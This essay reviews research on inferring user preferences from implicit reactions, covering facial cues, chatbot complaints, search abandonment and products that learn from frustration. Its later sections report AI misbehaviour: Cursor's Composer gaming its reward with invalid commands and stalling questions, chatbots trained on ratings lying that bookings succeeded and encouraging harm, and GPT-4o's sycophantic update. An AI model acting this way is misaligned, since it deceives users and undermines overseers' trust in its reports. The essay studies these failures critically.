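Models do much better on people whose data they were trained on than on new people. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Why the face?* using a neckband with two infrared cameras pointed up at the wearer's chin and cheeks. A program reconstructed the whole face from these images. The study used data from 25 people who watched 20 videos of human or robot failures and 10 control videos while a webcam also recorded them.

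The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50 per cent.

| What the model had to detect | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Failure video, from neck cameras | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| Failure video, from webcam and OpenFace | 78.5% | 63.2% |
| Failure video, from raw webcam images | – | 50.5% |
| Robot mistake, 2024 competition | – | 54.1% |
| User awkwardness, 2024 competition | – | 57.4% |
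| Failure video, 2026 competition | – | 50.4% |
| User's own prediction, 2026 competition | – | 57.2% |

The neck cameras gave the best result on new people. The model's ordinary accuracy was 65.8 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for always answering "control". The cameras were also the most intrusive method, and the researchers had to exclude five of the original 30 participants for reasons such as large earrings and badly adjusted cameras.

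For known people, accuracy rose to 84.7 per cent after the model trained on 5 per cent of a person's data. This may overstate how quickly the model learns to read reactions, because the researchers chose the 5 per cent at random from the whole session. That gave around 180 frames per person, or about six from each video. The model could have learned that someone leaned to the left during a particular failure video, then recognised the same posture a second later in the test data. This would help it identify the video without reading the person's reaction. A fairer test would use videos that the person had not yet seen.

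Liu and colleagues' models of successive errors have the same weakness. The models separated frames before the first failure from later ones, and also classified frames as before any failure or after the first, second or third with 84.1 per cent accuracy. But the researchers shuffled each person's data before dividing it into training and test sets, so almost identical moments could end up in both, and they did not test the models on new people. The frames without an error also always came first, so anything that changed during the conversation, such as the user's posture or distance from the camera, could help a model separate "before" from "after", whether or not the robot's failures had caused the change.

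The drop from known to new people probably has two causes. People express themselves differently, so a model needs to learn each person's habits. But part of the high score for known people may come from the model recognising the session. EMPATHIC's first test was better here because it held out a whole episode from each person, though still from the same sitting. The laundry robot's model might be trained on its owner in March and have to read her reactions in April, and none of these studies tested a gap like that.

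### Choosing the ground truth

Splitting training and test data well helps little if the labels measure the wrong thing. Most of the competition and neck-camera labels record what the system did or what was on the screen, which may not match what the person thought of it.

Suppose the laundry robot makes planned errors in half its trips, and its owner dislikes 70 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct trips. A model that predicted her opinions perfectly would agree with the error labels on 70 per cent of the errors and 90 per cent of the correct trips, for a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct trips surprised her, a model that detected only surprise would score 90 per cent. A designer who chose the model with the higher score would therefore pick the surprise detector, even though the other model predicts her preferences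 perfectly.

Outside observers bring a different bias. In the first study in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), 60 people described the emotions they saw in videos of someone doing crafts with a robot's help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, and its descriptions had an average similarity in meaning to theirs of .860, where 1 means identical. In the second study, a robot made deliberate mistakes while bringing 40 people the materials for bags of sweets. The model's descriptions were less similar to what these people wrote about their own feelings, averaging .693.

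This suggests that the model was better at describing how people looked than how they felt. But the tasks differed, and the users described their feelings after the event. Sparse descriptions can also score high on this scale. An older system that listed only an emotion and some objects, such as "neutral person, scissors, chair", scored .771 against the observers' descriptions. When the researchers compared only the emotion words, Gemini was not significantly better than the older system.

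The older system often assigned negative emotions to people whom observers described as focused or content. Its descriptions were more negative than the observers' by 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemini erred in the other direction, with descriptions that were more positive than the observers' by 0.58. Hong and colleagues treat Gemini's positive tone as a better match, but a model that describes people too positively can miss complaints.

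After the robot made mistakes, 31 of the 40 users preferred an apology adapted to the emotion Gemini detected to a fixed apology. Gemini's descriptions of how these 31 users felt did not match the users' own reports significantly better than its descriptions of the other nine did. People may like a robot that appears to notice their feelings, so their approval does not show that it understood those feelings.

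A designer can also wait to see what people do. *Early Detection of User Engagement Breakdown in Spontaneous Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2021) used signals such as gaze, speech and distance to predict when someone would walk away from a robot. Leaving is harder to fake than smiling, but a user may leave because she is bored with the robot or because she has a train to catch.

| Ground truth | Examples | What it can get wrong |
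|---|---|---|
| Planted error or failure video | Neck-camera study, 2026 competition | The person may not notice or mind the error, and surprise can pass for dislike |
| Payment tied to events | EMPATHIC | The person may not care about small sums, and losses may also be surprising |
| Outside annotator | 2024 and 2025 competitions | Polite smiles and frowns of concentration can fool annotators, and hidden dissatisfaction leaves no label |
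| The user's own report | Button presses after Furhat's remarks, emotions recalled by users of the crash cart | Politeness or faulty memory can change the answer, and having to report may change the reaction |
| Later choice or departure | Walking away from a robot | Habit, tiredness or a lack of alternatives can decide what the person does |

The 2025 competition shows how much the choice of label matters. In discussions with the social robot, annotators marked 85 system errors and 82 corrective interruptions by users. With the voice assistant, they marked 88 errors but only 27 interruptions. Users may have minded the assistant's errors less, or they may have found it harder or less natural to interrupt. A model trained to detect interruptions would treat their silence as satisfaction in either case. Cao and colleagues accept that their labels do not capture every error a user perceives,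 and chose them so that outsiders could apply them without asking users.

Private reports come closest to what a preference learner needs, even though a model could not predict them from the faces of Furhat's users. Combining them with a second kind of ground truth, planned errors, is safer still. If the laundry robot makes a planned error and its owner privately confirms that she minded, surprise alone cannot explain the label, and she does not have to recall the error unaided.

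### A short test procedure

For the laundry robot, a reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Write down what the model should detect, such as "she dislikes this route", and label each event using both the robot's record and the owner's private rating.
2. Include similar numbers of welcome and unwelcome events, announce a random half of each, and vary their order. Leave about eight seconds between them, and record periods when the robot is idle.
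3. Before training, set aside whole people to test how the model handles strangers. To test how well it adapts to one owner, set aside later days and events it has not met.
4. Choose the time window and the threshold using only the training data, then run the model once on the test data.
5. Compare it with a program that always gives the same answer and with one that knows the time and the type of event but cannot see the face. Also run it with each reaction paired with the wrong event. If it does just as well, it is not using the reactions.
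6. Report the share of disliked events it flags and the share of liked events it flags by mistake, separately for each person and for surprised, tired and accompanied users. Together these shares give the likelihood ratio of a warning. Calculate the margin of error from the number of people as well as the number of clips.

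## Reading reactions in chatbot conversations

A text chatbot can't see its users' faces, so it can judge their reactions only from their next message, if they send one. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, reads the answer and types "a pasta recipe without cream". She may be repeating an earlier condition that the answer ignored, or she may have just remembered that a guest can't eat dairy. Other reactions in text are just as ambiguous.

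| What the user does | A reading that reflects on the answer | A reading that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The answer was off the point | Her first request was vague |
| Corrects something | The answer contained an error | She has changed her mind, or she is the one who is wrong |
| Complains | The answer was useless | She is angry about the deadline she is working to |
| Says thank you | The answer solved her problem | She is polite to machines |
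| Asks a follow-up question | The answer left something out | A good answer made her curious |
| Leaves | She gave up | She has what she needed, or the doorbell rang |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback users give during chatbot conversations into five kinds: rephrasing, a correction with details, a bare statement that the answer is wrong, a request for clarification, and praise. One of the researchers read 300 conversations and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. Rephrasing (37) and requests for clarification (24) were the most common kinds, and only 9 cases were praise. The shortage of praise doesn't mean that few users were satisfied because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, users have less practical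 reason to thank a chatbot than to correct it, which can get them a better answer.

Feedback buttons produce even less evidence. *UXBench* (2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant and found 65 clicks on "dislike", 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. However, it counted a request as rephrased or repeated if it closely resembled the previous one. A satisfied user who translates a list of sentences one at a time, with the same instruction each time, might therefore be counted as dissatisfied.

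Even a plain complaint can be mistaken. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) includes a message to ChatGPT from a user who thought an answer was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

### Feedback in 109 conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using the same five feedback labels and a sixth for no feedback. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS, where people mostly try out chatbots to compare them. The other 34 came from WildChat, which is closer to everyday use and gave users free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

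Two of the authors independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on all six labels. People can therefore recognise these messages fairly consistently, but agreement between two readers doesn't show that they judged the user's feelings correctly.

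Negative feedback was common in later messages, and praise was rare. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25 after the researchers dropped one faulty conversation. However, they had reused LMSYS conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback.

These rates don't mean that nearly everyone is unhappy with chatbots. A user who likes the first answer may leave at once, so long conversations overrepresent people who still need something. The definition of negative feedback is also broad enough to include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", though the user may be pleased with the plot and want to add to it. If almost every late message counts as feedback, the label is of little use for distinguishing a bad answer from an unfinished task.

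### What comes before praise and complaints

To study more conversations, Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, so the results that follow depend on how well it did this. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged contained feedback. About two-thirds of all the messages in that test contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been slightly more precise. Only 26 per cent of the messages it labelled as praise were praise.

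The researchers compared requests that came before praise, requests that came before negative feedback, and random requests. They scored 1,000 of each kind from each collection for toxicity and rated their quality on seven criteria, such as specificity. Requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the chatbot to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

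| Average quality of the request | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Before negative feedback | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Before praise | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Praise followed the worst requests in LMSYS and, by a small margin, the best ones in WildChat. The WildChat average is high mainly because praised requests scored 0.55 for creativity, compared with 0.24 for random ones, though they were less specific and called for less technical accuracy. Praise can therefore follow a good short story in one collection and a successful attempt to get round the safety rules in another, and a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward both.

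Complaints might also come from people whose requests the chatbot refused, which would make them evidence about its rules rather than its competence. Liu, Zhang and Choi grouped similar answers to identify refusals. About 2.5 per cent of answers in LMSYS and under 1 per cent in WildChat were refusals, and the rate hardly differed among answers that drew praise, complaints or neither. Refusals are therefore too rare to explain most complaints. Poor requests may explain some complaints in LMSYS, where requests that led to complaints scored lower than random ones, but WildChat showed no such gap. Neither check accounts for users who changed their minds.

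### Training on the content of complaints

Users who complain often explain what was wrong, so a model could learn more from a complaint than from a frown. To test this, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answer had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one set given only the request, and another given the old answer and the user's complaint as well. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give these new answers to the original requests, using 20,000 conversations each time. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to random requests.

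The tests used MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder. The average prompt is 92 tokens (words or pieces of words) in MT-Bench and 499 in WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
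| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave both models their best scores on the short questions. On the long ones, it lowered Vicuna's score by about 5 points and Mistral's by about 20, compared with answering the same requests afresh. Training on LMSYS gave similar results on WildBench, with losses of 4 and 7.5 points. On MT-Bench, it raised Vicuna's score slightly (6.68 compared with 6.53) and made no difference to Mistral's.

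Another of their experiments suggests why. They used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare an answer written with the complaint in view and one written without it. Given only the original request, the model scored the answer that used the complaint higher in 19 per cent of LMSYS cases and 9 per cent of WildChat cases. Given the complaint as well, it did so in 48 and 44 per cent. The answers that used the complaint evidently contained things that users had asked for in the complaint but not in the original request.

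In training, the model sees the request without the complaint that came later. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and the training answer leaves out cream because of something she typed afterwards, the model learns to leave out cream for no visible reason. Guessing at unstated wishes may help with a short, vague question, but it can lead the model away from the user's instructions when she has spelled out what she wants in 500 tokens. Liu, Zhang and Choi offer this as one possible explanation. The other is that such training helps only with easier tasks. They tested neither explanation, but the reward model's choices fit the first.

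The weak detector may also have contributed. If it was as imprecise on the training data as in the test, about four in ten of the "complaints" were not feedback.

### Studies that found complaints and praise useful

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2024 study. They used a language model to extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from LMSYS, although in a test only 43 per cent of the passages it picked out matched those a person had marked. They then trained three models on roughly 8,400 answers that had drawn praise. A human judge, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons.

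But the original models were pretrained and had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any sample of decent chats should have improved them. When the researchers trained the largest model on random chats, GPT-4 rated it above the original 75 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the model trained on praised answers. Adding examples of criticised answers raised the figure to 79 per cent. Praise and criticism therefore helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from training on chats at all.

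This largely removes the apparent conflict with Liu, Zhang and Choi, who also tried making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. With WildChat data, the method raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 5.08. Vicuna, which had already learned from conversations, rose only from 6.09 to 6.15, and its WildBench score fell.

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model using user dissatisfaction and rely little on praise. They started from 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled 12 per cent as showing dissatisfaction and 5 per cent as showing satisfaction. Training begins with a short warm-up on 491 pairs of answers, then repeats three steps.

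1. Take an answer that left a user dissatisfied and treat it as the rejected answer.
2. Have the current model write a new answer to the same request, and treat this as the preferred one.
3. Adjust the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, then start again with the improved model.

After two rounds, the WildBench score of a model with 7 billion parameters had risen from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a model with 14 billion from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 38 to 47 per cent. However, its answers had also become longer, and its length-corrected score rose by only 3 points.

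Two further results make it doubtful that the users' complaints were responsible for the improvement. In the main experiment, the model was given the complaint and an instruction to improve when it wrote each new answer. Without either, the smaller model still scored 51.0. The researchers also ran the method on a dataset with no user complaints, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The larger model then reached 59.3, slightly more than with real user dissatisfaction. The models may have improved because they practised preferring their own new answers to worse ones. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two other training methods, but a more direct test would have used ordinary WildChat answers, which nobody had complained about, as the rejected ones.

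DRIFT's gains on WildBench hardly depended on the content of complaints, so DRIFT is consistent with the finding that this content didn't help there.

Researchers still disagree about whether a user's complaint helps a model correct its answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that it does, and that automatic judges miss the improvement. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect. Two models then revised the 2,000 faulty answers with and without a simulated complaint. The study also used 1,000 real complaints.

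| Share of revisions that fixed the problem | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Telling the models only that something was wrong still helped a little. In a smaller test with planted errors, it raised the larger model's rate from 86 to 90 per cent and the smaller model's from 49 to 60.

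The researchers then selected the real complaints that a model had addressed only when it could see them. They asked a strong language model to choose the better of two revisions, one that addressed the complaint and one that did not. It preferred the former in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. The reward model in the earlier study could have similarly undervalued responses that addressed real complaints, and perhaps GPT-4 did too when grading.

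The planted errors provide good evidence because the errors that a correct revision had to fix were known. The real complaints are weaker evidence. Another language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24). A revision written with the complaint in view is also bound to do better on a test of whether it addresses that complaint. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show that a model would learn to avoid repeating the error.

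Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48 per cent of real complaints asked for something that would improve the answer for everyone. As an example of the other kind, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Her complaint is excellent evidence of what she wants, so a chatbot can use it for the rest of her conversation. But it is poor evidence of what other users want, and a developer who trains on it could make the chatbot give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

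### Leaving without comment

Search engines had to interpret users' silent departures long before chatbots did, and they generally treated a search without a click as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out that the results page may have answered the question, as when someone looks up tomorrow's weather. They called this *good abandonment*. They found that potentially good abandonments made up a significant share of abandoned searches, and that good abandonment was more common on phones than on computers. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) adds interruptions and aimless searching to the reasons for leaving.

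AI-written answers on the search results page have made clicks even harder to interpret. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each of 6,904 searches had succeeded.

| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a result | 4,684 | 325 |
| Did not click | 1,008 | 887 |

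Abandoning a search was evidence of failure, even though 53 per cent of abandoned searches were successful. Of the unsuccessful searches, 73 per cent ended without a click, compared with 18 per cent of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Abandonment therefore raised the probability of failure from 18 to 47 per cent. These figures apply only to this sample, in which Hwang and colleagues deliberately included extra sessions of the kinds that are hard to interpret.

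Their model tries to separate good abandonment from bad. It counts time spent on the page towards success if the user doesn't scroll far down or reword the search in a way that suggests a struggle. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned searches was 68 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. If it is equally accurate on good and bad abandonment, a prediction of failure raises the probability that an abandoned search failed from 47 to about 65 per cent.

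The judges didn't ask the users, so they may have missed some dissatisfaction. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), some users gave much lower ratings than outside readers did because replies were too short, too slow or too aggressive. People who read a transcript afterwards don't experience the delays.

Chatbot conversations provide less evidence of user satisfaction than web searches do. Many satisfied searchers click on a result, so the lack of a click is informative. But every chatbot user eventually leaves, satisfied or not, so leaving alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. Any evidence has to come from when the user leaves and what happened just before. Leaving after a third attempt to rephrase a question suggests dissatisfaction, but leaving after one clear answer is ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026), a system for improving AI agents,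 nevertheless treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, on a par with a thumbs-down.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how many failures pass without comment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it flagged something as having gone wrong in 62,557. In 79 per cent of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common type was the "walkaway", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes as a conversation that stops with the user's goal unresolved.

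This is good evidence that complaints are a poor way to count errors, but weaker evidence that silent users were dissatisfied. A language model inferred each user's goal and classified whether the answer had met it, and some of these users may have left satisfied. Many also had little chance to complain, since 63 per cent of the conversations contained only one user message. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50 per cent.

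Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 42 per cent to under 10 per cent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user read the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them.

Chat logs often contain too little evidence to determine what a user preferred. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked for advice on buying something. In 49, the user sent no relevant message afterwards, and none of the other 18 showed whether the user had bought anything.

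### Products that track or learn from frustration

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code, including part of its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code appears to search users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was negative. It matches words against a list rather than using a language model. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, thinks the log doesn't affect the assistant's replies and that Anthropic uses it only to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

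A word list can't distinguish a programmer swearing at the assistant from one swearing at her own bug, and it misses frustrated users who stay polite. If Kim is right about the list's purpose, these errors may not matter much, since they should affect successive releases about equally as long as the users and their tasks stay similar. They would matter far more if a company used the same log to judge a single answer or a single user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it.

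Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes further and trains on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, updates the model, runs it through a set of tests and releases the new version, all in about five hours. They say the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data.

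In a comparison between versions, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the share of Composer's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28 per cent. The second figure makes the first stronger evidence of satisfaction, because users who had just given up complaining would have had no reason to keep more of the edits. But delays also fell by 10.3 per cent, so shorter waits may have made some users less irritated. The company gives no margins of error.

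Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Its developers had discarded any example in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

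## Deciding how much weight reactions should carry

Cursor trains its coding model directly on its users' reactions. A developer with a reaction model could instead ignore its output, use it to decide when to ask the user a question, or combine it with explicit feedback. The choice depends on how good the reaction model is and how much harm its mistakes would do.

### When a frown justifies a question

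Suppose the owner's frown has raised the probability that she dislikes the kitchen route to 50 per cent. The robot can keep the route, change it or ask her. In this invented example, keeping a route she dislikes costs 4, changing one she likes also costs 4, and interrupting her with a question costs 1. If p is the probability that she dislikes the route, and she always answers correctly, the average costs are:

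- 4p for keeping the route
- 4 × (1 − p) for changing it
- 1 for asking

At 50 per cent, keeping the route and changing it each have an expected loss of 2, so the robot should ask, which has a loss of 1. Below 25 per cent, it should keep the route without asking, because the expected loss from keeping it, 4p, is then less than 1. Above 75 per cent, it should change the route without asking.

If she answers correctly only 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2, and asking is best only when the probability of dislike is between 30 and 70 per cent. Her frown at an unannounced trip put that probability at 29 per cent, so it would no longer justify a question.

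These limits depend on the penalties for asking and for each mistake. If the robot has parked across the back door, and leaving it there carries a penalty of 40 if she minds, asking is worthwhile once the probability that she minds reaches 2.5 per cent, so the robot should ask even if she shows no reaction. But if asking carries a penalty of more than 2 and each mistake carries a penalty of 4, asking is never best.

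Some reaction models are too weak to affect the decision, and the robot's developer might as well ignore them. When people watched silent clips of Furhat's users and judged that the robot had made a mistake, their judgement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Evidence of that strength would raise a 20 per cent probability of dislike to 23 per cent, and the robot should keep the route in either case.

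### Asking and acting on a frown

A false alarm does much less harm if the robot responds by asking a question than if it changes its behaviour. The table shows the total harm from 100 changes to the robot's routine, 20 of which the owner dislikes. In the middle column, she frowns at 40 per cent of the changes she dislikes and 10 per cent of the others. In the last column, she frowns at 16 per cent of both, so her frowns give no evidence of her preferences.

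| What the robot does | Cost if frowns are informative | Cost if frowns are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every change | 80 | 80 |
| Asks after every frown | 64 | 83 |
| Reverses every change she frowns at | 80 | 118 |
| Asks after every change | 100 | 100 |

Even when the user's frowns are informative, a robot that reverses every change she frowns at does no better than one that ignores her face, because it corrects 8 changes she dislikes but undoes 8 she likes. Asking her after every frown saves 16 points if the frowns are informative and loses only 3 if they are not.

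However, asking only when she frowns misses the unhappiness she doesn't show. Of the 64 points, 48 come from the 12 changes she dislikes without frowning. The robot should also ask at a few random moments, to learn how often she dislikes something but doesn't frown.

People also find questions more annoying the more often they are asked. Candon told AIhub that constant reminders to give feedback might irritate people or make them worse at their task, and suggested that a good time to ask might be when someone visibly reacts. In one of her studies, the small humanoid robot that played Space Invaders reminded people to give feedback, either so that "I" could be a better teammate or so that "we" could be a better team. People didn't give more feedback with the "we" wording, but they felt that their feedback was more helpful.

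### Combining reactions with explicit feedback

Bayes' rule can combine a frown with an answer by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If the owner's frown has made the odds of dislike even, an answer of "I don't like it", with its likelihood ratio of 19, raises the probability of dislike to 95 per cent. If she says she likes the route instead, the probability falls to 5 per cent.

This method can tolerate a poor reaction model as long as the explicit feedback is strong. If her frown were no evidence at all, the correct probabilities after the two answers would be 83 and 1 per cent, and the robot's best action after each answer would not change. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the frown and the answer are independent once her preference is known. A polite owner may smile and tell the robot that the route is lovely, and the robot would then count her politeness twice.

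Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined implicit and explicit feedback in a task where a robot passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. The implicit feedback was what the person did with the ingredients, and the explicit feedback was a press of a "good" or "bad" button. If someone puts cheese on before sauce, the robot infers that it should also hand over the cheese first. The method assumes that the probability of a person taking action a in situation s follows

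P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × R(s, a)),

where R is the value of the action to her and β is how consistently she chooses the best one. Suppose putting the cheese on first is worth 1 point more to her than starting with sauce. With β = 1 she is about 2.7 times as likely to start with cheese, and with β = 10 about 22,000 times. A robot that sets β too high will therefore read a careless choice as a firm preference.

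Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 people who each made ten pizzas, then tested the method on recordings of 21 real people who each made three. The real participants had chosen their preferences from a list, so the researchers could check the estimates. In the table, error is the distance between the estimated and the true preferences.

| Feedback used | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Robot actions that would conflict with real people's preferences |
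|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

Combining button presses with the person's actions was clearly best in simulation, where people pressed a button after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one. With real people, the differences in error could be due to chance (p = .07), and adding the buttons did not reduce the number of conflicts. The real data give stronger support for the conclusion that buttons alone tend to be a poor source, perhaps because people busy with a pizza do not press them enough.

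Actions in a shared task are also easier to interpret than faces, since a person who dislikes having cheese first will usually not put it on first, however tired she is. Candon began with faces, and says in the AIhub interview that an early model could use people's expressions, gaze and head position to predict fairly well which behaviour they preferred, but that using implicit feedback alone was so hard that she turned to combining it with explicit feedback. Her doctoral dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), lists broader kinds of implicit feedback among the open problems.

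### Why training on reactions is different

Training directly on reactions appeals to developers because it gives a system far more feedback than an occasional signal of success. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles using rewards decoded from people's brain responses. It did much better than an arm trained on sparse rewards and about as well as one trained on a detailed reward written by hand. Brain responses are harder to fake for an audience than smiles, but they could reflect surprise as well as disapproval.

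Training a system on user reactions changes its behaviour, which can break the link between reaction and preference. Using reactions only for measurement leaves the behaviour unchanged. When the owner is alone in her kitchen, her smile is reasonable evidence that she likes a change to the robot's route. But if the robot is rewarded for each smile, it may discover that telling a joke makes her smile 80 per cent of the time, whatever she thinks of the route. It will then joke on every trip, and her smiles will no longer be evidence of what she thinks of the route. The robot did not tell jokes before training, so testing the reaction model at that stage would not have exposed the problem. Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley-faces is an extreme version of the same failure.

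Picking the behaviour with the best reactions also exaggerates how good it is. If reaction scores and preferences are normally distributed with a correlation of .30, a behaviour that scores 2 standard deviations above average on reactions is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in preference. The rest of its score comes from other causes of good reactions, which training also rewards.

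### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Explicit feedback has the same weakness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence and drug abuse in users who wanted encouragement.

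When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) often showed no change. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling instead.

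Williams and colleagues did not study real users, so their experiments show what a chatbot can learn if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people reward them. Evidence from real products followed within months.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started a full rollback on 28 April. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

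OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain.

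Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it after it did well in trials with a small number of users. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained to get good ratings of the same kind. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. The company has since said it would add one, and would block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

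Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide the clearest comparison of measuring and training. At Meta, they built a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. They call hearts implicit feedback, but hearts are explicit in the sense used here, because a user has to press and hold a message and then select the heart.

The model worked very well as a measuring tool. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to get hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of .95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two new versions partly on the model's predictions and compared them with a version trained without those predictions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

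| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

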